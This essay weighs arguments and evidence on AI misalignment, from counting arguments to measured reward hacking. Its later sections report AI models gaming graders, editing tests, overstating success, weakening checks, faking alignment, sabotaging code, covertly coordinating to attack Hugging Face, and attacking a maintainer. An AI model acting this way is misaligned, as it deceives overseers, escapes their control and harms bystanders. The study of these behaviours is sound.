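Matthew Barnett, commenting on another copy of the essay, agreed that a uniform probability over goals is a really bad model, but he thought "no evidence" was too strong and 0.1% too confident. He found it a more plausible worry that training data and rewards could favour AIs that scheme over honest ones. Belrose replied that she felt no need to address this without a concrete proposal. Barnett had at least pointed to a mechanism, though. The experiment with the persuasive answers shows how one part of it could work, because the training rewarded looking right, but it would take more than that to produce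 a system with secret long-term plans.

### What to count

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake. He argued that they should have counted programs, or settings of a network's parameters, rather than functions. Many different programs can compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them.

To see why, suppose every program is exactly 1,000 bits long and a rule for addition takes up 100 of them. The program never uses the other 900 bits, so they can be anything, and 2<sup>900</sup> programs contain the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes up 600 bits, only 400 are free, so 2<sup>400</sup> programs contain that particular table. Programs with the rule therefore outnumber programs with the table by a factor of 2<sup>500</sup>. This way of counting favours a network that learns to add, so the parody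 no longer works.

Another participant applied the same idea to goals. A program that takes whatever stray bits come next as its goal is shorter than one that spells out helpfulness. So a count that correctly predicts that networks generalise might also predict that an AI will have an arbitrary goal.

This is a better argument than the one Belrose and Pope parodied, but it depends on the assumption that training favours whatever is short in some programming language. Belrose and Pope had already objected that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "whatever training tends to produce", then calling arbitrary goals simple repeats the conclusion. If it means something else, someone has to show that training favours simplicity in that sense. A sceptical participant asked what counting goals still adds once we weight them by simplicity, and gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in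 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but we can be confident that it is close to 0.6.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much a probability depends on what we count. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

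- If we pick the two endpoints at random, we can rotate the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the point must be in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
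- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it must fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The three methods each treat the possibilities as equally likely, but they give different answers. The question has no answer until we specify how to choose the chord. Similarly, "a random goal" means something different depending on whether we count goals as English sentences, computer programs or settings of a network.

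A commenter replied that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny part of the space on almost any way of dividing it up, unless we put in a lot of very specific information. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small part would produce one with legs, yet it is not very hard for a selection process to favour legs.

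The commenter seems right that friendliness requires specific information. But a language model's training data contain a lot of specific information about what people want, so the important question is how much of it ends up shaping the system's goals. The author accepts that counting possible goals provides some evidence, but thinks we should give it less weight the further it departs from how developers actually train these systems.

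### Bob's dinner

Carlsmith himself relies on what he calls the hazy counting argument rather than the strict one. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training won't select one. In his reply under Belrose and Pope's essay, he defended this with the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, Carlsmith says, it would be strange to be confident that Bob didn't eat Chinese food.

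That seems right, although the probability of a Chinese meal depends on what we count. It is 91% if we count restaurants and 33% if we count cuisines. Now suppose we learn that the city also has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and that Bob played golf last week. Counting venues would have led us to expect a trip to the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our minds much about Bob's dinner. Similarly, he thinks the success of neural networks at generalising shows that counting would have misled us about whether they generalise, but leaves us fairly ignorant about which goals they learn.

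The story also shows that a little evidence can override the count, since the number of restaurants hardly matters once we learn that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese. Carlsmith accepts this, and says he is happy to give counting arguments less attention if we have active evidence that training disfavours schemers. His version is therefore a claim about where to start when we know very little, and it gives us a reason not to dismiss schemers, which is much weaker than a reason to expect them.

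### Goals that look the same in training

A stronger reply to the critics is that developers select systems by their behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model may learn to plan towards its own objective, which has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. For example, a network trained only on white dogs and darker cats can classify every training example correctly by learning that white animals are dogs.

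Let *A* be the intended goal and *B* a different one that would produce exactly the same behaviour throughout training. The training data are then equally likely under both, so by Bayes' rule

P(*A* | data) / P(*B* | data) = P(*A*) / P(*B*).

However long training goes on, its scores never favour *A* over *B*. This is correct, so Garfinkel's developers can't always rely on seeing the cushions. But by itself it shows only that a dangerous goal remains possible. The ratio on the right depends on which goals the training method tends to produce, and it could be a million to one in either direction.

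More varied training can also decide between goals that had fitted the training data equally well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an agent that learned to go to the place where a coin had always been during training, and ignored the coin once researchers moved it. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. The agent learned to look for the coin even though an enormous number of bizarre goals would have fitted the mixed levels equally well.

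It would be harder to break the tie with a schemer, which has a reason to answer every problem correctly, including any that its developers add. This reply does supply a mechanism, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* calls deceptive alignment. It works only if the system already has a goal that extends beyond training, understands its situation well enough, and expects that playing along will serve that goal. These are claims about particular systems, and counting goals can't establish any of them.

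Belrose and Pope doubt that there is always a fact about which goal a system "really" has. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Since nearly all the small black dots in the frog's pond are flies, evolution could not distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at black dots. They answer that the frog doesn't need a precise inner goal, only behaviour that works in the situations it is likely to meet. That answer works for a frog in its pond, but if somebody flicks a pellet past it, the two goals no longer have the same target, because the pellet is a black dot and not a fly. People who worry about powerful AI are concerned with situations that training didn't include.

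For the same reason, Belrose and Pope reject the picture of a mind with a goal slot attached to a general engine for achieving goals. A network with a fully general engine has to learn much that is useless for its actual task, so they don't expect training to produce one. This supports Garfinkel's point about entanglement.

They also argue that a system with an explicit inner objective needn't pursue it in any wider sense. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They would expect the system to find plans that exploit the scorer's weaknesses, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They wouldn't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, however many plans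 it considers. This is quite a persuasive argument against scheming, but a plan that avoids lawsuits by never operating is still a perverse instantiation, and a patient who needs the operation could die.

### Imitation instead of a random draw

In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein object to treating an AI's ultimate goals as a random draw from all possible goals. They attribute this assumption to the classic arguments, which isn't quite fair to Bostrom, since he expected that we could learn something about a machine's goals from its origins. The description better fits the talk about random minds that annoyed Goertzel.

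Their positive argument is that language models learn most of their abilities by imitating human writing, so their goals should roughly resemble human goals. They find it hard to imagine such a model counting and recounting a pile of paperclips while consuming the world. Unlike Garfinkel's windows example, this argument gives a specific reason why the third premise of the counting argument fails for systems trained this way. But roughly human goals can still vary widely, since an AI that imitates people could pick up their dishonesty as well as their decency.

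Developers also no longer train models only by imitation. They train reasoning models further by rewarding long chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, mostly in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the result. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the training of AlphaZero, whose strategies can look alien to human players, and suggest that such models may return to the strange behaviour that the older arguments predicted. This gives the pessimists a mechanism, because rewarding correct answers does nothing directly to preserve the human-like goals a model started with. How far the goals change depends on how much of this training developers do and what else they reward.

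## What trained systems do with imperfect goals

Reading the examples as predictions assumes that a trained system will pursue whatever its developers reward, or something close to it. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is generally false. (This is the Turner of the power-seeking theorems, who disputed *Magical Categories* as TurnTrout.) Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the computations that led up to it more likely to run again in similar situations. Those computations were presumably about rubbish and bins, so the press strengthens habits concerned with them. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of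 putting rubbish away.

Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will aim at reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet it didn't produce people who aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, so we can't tell from an agent's scores which of these it is pursuing. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to explore so thoroughly that a real one would soon kill itself. Turner says an algorithm with that guarantee would force you to cross the world for cocaine if the drug was rewarding enough.

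If Turner is right, the highest-scoring outcome on a reward function is a poor guide to what the trained system will do, so it matters less that this outcome is terrible. But he later limited the argument to policy gradient methods, one family of training algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also admitted that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model, which is now the most important case. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward, so by Turner's own account of training, rewards could strengthen thoughts about the grader.

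### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's reward is hard to distinguish from one that aims to do the task, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to separate them. They took copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers completing the task. They then gave each version a coding task that it could complete only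 by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap would be zero for a model that ignored its grader and negative for one that followed the leadership. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents instead described conflicts between users and developers, so the model had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

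This counts against the idea that training with rewards produces a system that pursues only its task. It doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim that a system won't primarily value the reward signal for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly and don't distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations, and these copies of o3 were not the product people used. Still, a model that does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, even against its developers' wishes, is closer to Bostrom's machine than Turner's robot is.

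### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Learned aims can also depart from the reward in ways that make the system score badly on it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training it shared its world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this one as well, skilfully avoiding obstacles while collecting repeated penalties that it could observe. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck was a failure of capability, like the bad wiring in Grace's satnav example, whereas the agent that followed the wrong bot was still capable but had the wrong goal, like the satnav with the wrong address.

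The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten example dialogues in which it asked the user for two unknown values and then worked out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" In every example, the model had asked a question before giving the answer.

None of these systems reached the optimum of its specification, so they are evidence against the forecast that trained systems will do so. They do support the weaker forecast that trained systems will sometimes pursue goals nobody intended. The failures were also fairly easy to fix. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept hoarding shields after the last monster had gone, but agents trained on 100-step games didn't.

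In a third experiment, an agent that kept learning as it worked got a reward for each tree it chopped down. Once it had become good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest, and its rewards collapsed. A few trees eventually grew back, and after a long wait the agent learned to leave enough standing. In another version, no trees could grow back once the forest was gone. There the agent destroyed the forest before learning to preserve it, and could not recover.

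Developers usually revise the reward when they see bad behaviour, as Garfinkel's developers would with the dust robot. They also limit how hard they optimise, which can help even with a poor proxy, as Marklund and colleagues' third theorem shows. For all these reasons, a bad optimum is weaker grounds for a forecast than it first appears. But revision works only if people notice the failure and can undo it.

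### How much error a system can tolerate

The stories also assume that a small mistake in a goal is enough for disaster. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts this for a system that has long-term goals of its own and optimises for them extremely hard. But he thinks developers should aim instead for a system that follows instructions safely. The most important motivations in such a system make it reject options such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. These motivations apply to actions rather than the distant future. They can work in quite alien ways, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. He compares such a system to image classifiers, which people can fool with doctored pictures that no human would misread, but which are still reliable enough for practical use.

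This tolerance has a limit, for the same reason that a scoring function can be safe to consult but not to maximise. A system that comes across only a few harmful plans will probably be averse to all of them, but one that badly wants some outcome may search through so many plans that it finds a harmful one its aversion doesn't cover. Carlsmith recognises this problem, so he wants systems to have no long-term goals beyond those that following instructions requires. He also says that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down power seems extremely dangerous, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

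His argument weakens the step from "the goal is slightly wrong" to "the result is a catastrophe". How much it weakens that step depends on whether training produces systems that reject bad options. To find out, we need to look at how trained systems behave.

### Cases without a denominator

In the most famous case, from 2016, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind collected many more cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes two of them. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it, so that the human judge thought it had succeeded. A simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk used a bug in the simulator to slide along.

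These are real trained systems, which makes them better existence proofs than the smile story. They show that ordinary training can reward the wrong thing. But people add a case to such a list because something went wrong, and nobody counted the runs that went well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the list. The same 50 cases could come from 100 trained agents, a failure rate of 50%, or from a million, a failure rate of 0.005%.

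The boat also differs from Bostrom's machine in that it couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the CoastRunners agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played.

### Counting the runs

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measured how often o3 hacked its reward on two collections of programming and AI research tasks. The model did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST. On RE-Bench, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder. When o3 had to write fast code, for example, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned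 that. It also disabled the mechanism that would have let the scorer measure its true running time.

METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. The model planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when asked not to cheat. The figure was 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 70% again when the prompt explained that researchers would use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease. A request to use only the methods the designer intended gave 95%. With 20 runs, a difference of ten points is only two runs, so these figures don't show that any instruction helped or hurt. They do show that o3 often hacked when told not to. METR knew of only one such case among the people who had tried its tasks, even though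 they earned more for higher scores. (People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. If the description implies that a function should return 2, for example, the test requires 3. Models are told to follow the description and to stop if a test is flawed, so any solution that passes must have cheated, and nobody has to judge each run. When a single expected answer was changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on repairs to real software projects, but on only 2.9% of tasks based on short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

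*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied the more ordinary situation in which a task has an honest solution but a shortcut is available. Across the 13 models tested, the share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). One task required searching a large log for certain records, and in one run o3 copied the answers from a file meant only for the grader. Models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

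*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks with artificial data. Its judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, and prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate of hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. Rogero cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which reported that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

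| Study | Situation | How often the system gamed the test |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | HCAST tasks | 0.7% (o3) |
| METR, 2025 | One RE-Bench task, scoring program visible | 100% (o3) |
| Zhong and colleagues | No honest solution can pass | 2.9% and 76% (GPT-5, two sets of tasks) |
| Thaman | An honest solution exists | 0% to 13.9% (13 models) |
| *BAITBENCH* | Researchers planted a shortcut | 57.1% (seven agents together) |

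Averaging the percentages in the table would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing methods, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It recommends reporting, alongside any rate, what the model could inspect, how many independent runs the researchers did, how they decided what counted as reward hacking, and whether the behaviour continues once they close the loophole. Each percentage in the table is the probability of gaming given a certain kind of opportunity. To forecast how often gaming will happen in general use, we would also need to know how common each kind of opportunity is.

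### What raises and lowers the rate

Comparisons within a study are more informative, because the opportunity for gaming stays the same. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, used eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, the model handles customer complaints and has to send each customer a link for rating its service, so it can raise its ratings by not sending the link to rude customers. In another, it sorts a user's emails and can hide one that recommends a better email assistant. They tested four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming was higher after the training for all four, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

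Thaman found the same pattern in two DeepSeek models with the same initial training. The one then trained mainly by reinforcement learning took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. It was about 23 times as likely to cheat, but it still didn't cheat in most runs. The models also differed in ways other than the amount of reinforcement learning. These results fit Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that rewarding correct answers would bring back some of the behaviour in the older stories. The evidence is less clear on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists one study in which they cheated less, and others in which they cheated more, except among one company's models.

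Closing loopholes works well when people know about them. Thaman made simple changes, such as removing the grader's files from the model's reach, and the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved as many tasks as before. Zhong and colleagues got a large effect just by changing the prompt. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of their looser prompts and 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt asked for code that met the description *and* passed every test, so it's debatable whether passing the tests went against anyone's wishes. But the rate was also above 85% under a prompt that mentioned only the description and told the model not to modify the tests.

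Punishing a model for cheating is riskier than removing the chance to cheat. METR warns that if developers use a second model to catch and penalise hacks, they also reward hacks that the second model misses. The rate of cheating would then appear to fall faster than it did.

Learning to cheat can also change a model's other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and Wright (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic uses for its products. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretended to share its trainers' aims in 50% of its responses, and tried to sabotage code, including the study's own, in 12% of tests. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour from casual chats but not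 from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, perhaps because it then had no reason to associate cheating with disobedience.

This is a possible route from a minor fault to a serious one, and it starts from a real training method. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the percentages don't measure how often ordinary training leads from one to the other. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's production environments.

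### Ordinary use

Tests can exaggerate or hide a tendency, so studies of real work are useful. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Transluce used a language model to look for two faults: claiming more success than the evidence supported, and weakening checks on the agent's work without permission. It counted a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. In a public collection of sessions, severe cases of each fault occurred in just under 2%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% for the first fault and 0.0% for the second. The two sets of sessions came from different users with different projects, so there is no single rate even in ordinary use.

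Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a broader definition. They counted episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118 in 20,574 sessions, or about four for every five sessions. In 90.5% of the episodes, the result was wasted effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage. The overall rate fell over time, but false reports and broken rules made up a growing share of the episodes. Developers can't object to faults they don't notice, so the true number of faults is higher, and the unnoticed ones may differ in kind.

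Tang and colleagues also sorted the episodes by type. In 27%, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, usually in an understandable way. For example, one developer asked for a list split into pages and got a list that scrolled forever. The most common type, at 38%, was the violation of an explicit instruction. This result doesn't fit the expectation that AI systems will behave like Bostrom's machine, which obeys the exact words of its instructions but ignores their purpose.

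### Incidents and replays

In 2026 OpenAI published a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. In the most serious, as Rogero describes it, models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later to take control of it. OpenAI discovered this in early July, removed their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

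An incident like this proves that such behaviour is possible outside a story, but one occurrence can't tell us whether it was a fluke. Investigators can help settle that by recreating the circumstances and running the model many times. If it attacks in one of 100 runs, the original incident was probably a fluke. If it attacks in 30, the tendency is strong, and the true rate is probably between about 20% and 40%. Investigators can also follow Dennett's advice about turning the knobs by changing one detail at a time, observing a real machine instead of relying on the reader's intuition.

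For example, investigators might suspect that a model attacked only because it thought the target was part of an exercise. They could rerun the scenario and tell the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. If it attacked just as often, that explanation would look weaker. They could also run a newer model through the same scenario. If the newer model attacked less but said more often that it was being tested, they couldn't be sure how much it had improved.

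Replaying a scenario doesn't measure how often it arises. If a model attacks in 30% of replays, but the scenario arises in one session in 100,000, we should expect three attacks per million sessions from this scenario. Investigators also choose scenarios in which something went wrong, so the attack rate in those scenarios will usually be higher than in ones nobody had reason to replay.

Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and could not find a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning was less common in its more recent models, and it suspects that changes in training were responsible. Its tests before release had not indicated misconduct this severe.

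### The objection to staged demonstrations

Much of the other evidence about misbehaviour comes from scenarios that researchers set up to elicit it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and had no clear theory to test, and Summerfield and his colleagues see the same faults in some of the AI research. If a model deceives someone in a scenario that practically invites it to, researchers have learned that it can deceive people, but not whether it tends to.

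This is a fair criticism of any single striking transcript. One reply is that researchers stage scenes to discover problems before they occur elsewhere, and that similar behaviour does later occur. Anthropic (2026) describes its staged tests as an active search for bad behaviour under controlled conditions, and also mentions a real case. After a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This shows that such behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory, though one more anecdote can't show how often.

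Although staged tests are artificial, they can show what makes a behaviour more or less common if they include comparisons. Højmark and colleagues changed only what o3 believed about its grader, and Zhong and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the tasks the same. Staged tests can also understate bad behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may look better in it than it would at work. In an example reproduced by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised a choice between its user and its grader as a test, and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

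### How closely this resembles the stories

Reward hacking by language models resembles the stories in the respect that critics found hardest to believe. Loosemore thought that no coherent intelligence could understand its programmers' objections and carry on regardless. When o3 returned the scorer's own answer, it satisfied the letter of its task, and when asked, it could say that this wasn't what the user wanted. Something like Bensinger's genie that knows but doesn't care is therefore more than a logical possibility. (o3 may have regarded the task as a sort of game in which tricks are allowed, as METR concedes, but this explanation fits less well when the prompt forbids cheating.)

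The resemblance is much weaker in single-mindedness. A smile-maximiser would never hand its task back, because that produces no smiles. But when Zhong and colleagues let models report a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's rate of cheating on software repairs with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the cheating also ended with the task. After o3 obtained its score, it didn't take over more computers to obtain the same score more reliably, as Bostrom's paperclip factory would.

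The difference in scale between real cases and Bostrom's examples is less reassuring than it was in 2025, when METR could describe the cheating it had seen as relatively benign. The attack on Hugging Face involved many systems working together and harmed people who had nothing to do with the test. Bostrom expects a machine to treat whatever it can reach as a means to its goal, and the attack was a small version of that. Still, its apparent aim was to pass particular tests. Carlsmith, writing before the attack, said that nobody had yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. Models had misbehaved to complete a task, to be helpful, or perhaps to preserve themselves, and the attack seems to be a case of misbehaving to complete a task.

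The evidence so far supports the prediction that capable systems will sometimes knowingly cheat when they can game a reward, but it gives little support to the prediction that they will turn the world into whatever the reward measures.

### Whether good behaviour can count against the prediction

A pessimist may reply that current systems are too weak to show their real aims, or are hiding them. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, finds this reply suspicious and compares it to one made in debates about God. An atheist points to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer burning to death unseen in a forest fire, and infers that it probably serves none. A sceptical theist replies that human minds are too limited to judge, since God may have reasons we can't grasp. Bostrom blocks the same kind of inference, from an AI's good behaviour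 in confinement to its safety, by replying that a machine with bad goals would behave well until it was too strong to stop.

Without a limit, this argument makes every test worthless. Danaher remarks that a machine could also pretend to be stupid, so for all we know Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson is already biding its time. He sees two ways to respond and doesn't choose between them. We can treat this consequence as absurd and conclude that something is wrong with the argument, just as we ignore philosophical doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Or we can accept it, in which case we should be more alarmed than Bostrom is and probably stop all AI research.

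The force of Danaher's objection depends on how reliably a treacherous machine could conceal its treachery. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a machine is treacherous, and that a safe machine would pass every test. If a treacherous machine would also pass every test, a million passes leave the probability at 50%. But if it would fail one test in 1,000, independently each time, it would have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row, and a machine that passed them all would have about a 5% probability of being treacherous. Danaher's objection is therefore decisive against someone who assumes perfect concealment from the start, but has no force against someone who gives concealment a definite failure rate and updates on the results.

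There is some reason to expect that a system hiding its aims will slip. Perfect concealment requires it to recognise every test and never make a revealing mistake, and systems will probably acquire these abilities gradually and unevenly. The models that cheated in 2025 often described what they were doing in plain words, which a skilled deceiver would avoid. Researchers also do not have to wait for a slip. Højmark and colleagues wanted to distinguish two kinds of model that would behave identically in ordinary tests, and they made the difference measurable by changing the models' beliefs about the grader.

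Carlsmith makes the related complaint that people who worry about AI often count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. They should learn from both, and how much depends on how closely the test resembles the situation they care about and whether the model could tell that it was a test. Anthropic's models passed its checks before release and later caused incidents, so a clean record should count only modestly. But it should count for something, and a pessimist who makes a forecast should be able to name a result that would lower it. Otherwise, Danaher's objection stands. One candidate would be a shrinking gap in the promise-breaking experiment as training continues, in models that show no sign of recognising the test.

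## What an estimate of probability needs beyond the examples

The smile story assumes that somebody has built the machine and that nobody can stop it. To get a probability of catastrophe from the story, we have to estimate how likely both assumptions are to be true together. This estimate needs at least five premises, and the examples help with only some of them.

| Premise | What the examples contribute |
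|---|---|
| Someone builds a system that pursues outcomes in a sustained way. | Nothing. They assume it. |
| Its goal departs from what people want. | Some support for goals that people write down, little for goals that a system learns |
| The departure matters at the highest-scoring outcome the system can reach. | The most support. A goal can work well for ordinary outcomes and have a terrible optimum. |
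| The system can reach that outcome. | Nothing. The storyteller grants it the power. |
| Nobody corrects the system in time. | A little. Bostrom's machine with the happy sponsor illustrates how a flaw could stay hidden. |

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first premise, times the probability of the second if the first is true, and so on. Suppose the stories convince a reader to put the second and third premises at 100%. If she gives each of the other three 50%, the total is 12.5%. If she gives each of them 10%, it is 0.1%. The stories can't help her choose between 50% and 10% for those three. Measured rates of reward hacking can help her estimate the second premise, at least for systems like the ones researchers have tested.

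### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to fill in such numbers is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It estimates the chance that a certain kind of AI system will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

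| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
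| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct, and he rounds the result to 5%. He would add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. He also gives a three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which comes to 4.6%. The shorter version should give the higher total, because any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, but a difference of half a point hardly matters here. When he tried low and high values for the six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

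The inputs are his own judgements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. This is true in the sense that there are no past cases to count, but a list of inputs at least lets a critic identify any that look wrong.

Perverse instantiation bears mainly on the third premise. Carlsmith expects problems with proxies to make a system's objectives hard to control, but he gives the premise only 40% because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many faults before deployment. If we change only this number, the total is 12.8% multiplied by the new value.

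| Probability of premise 3 | Total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 80% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

So even a reader who became certain that alignment is hard would end up below 13% if her other estimates stayed the same. But whatever persuaded her would probably change her estimates for the later premises too. If she raised the third and fourth to 80% and the fifth to 60%, the total would be 19%.

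In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. The probability of the third premise would have to exceed 78% to account for the rise alone. The probabilities of the first two premises now look too low as well, since companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Raising both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives a total of 9.9%.

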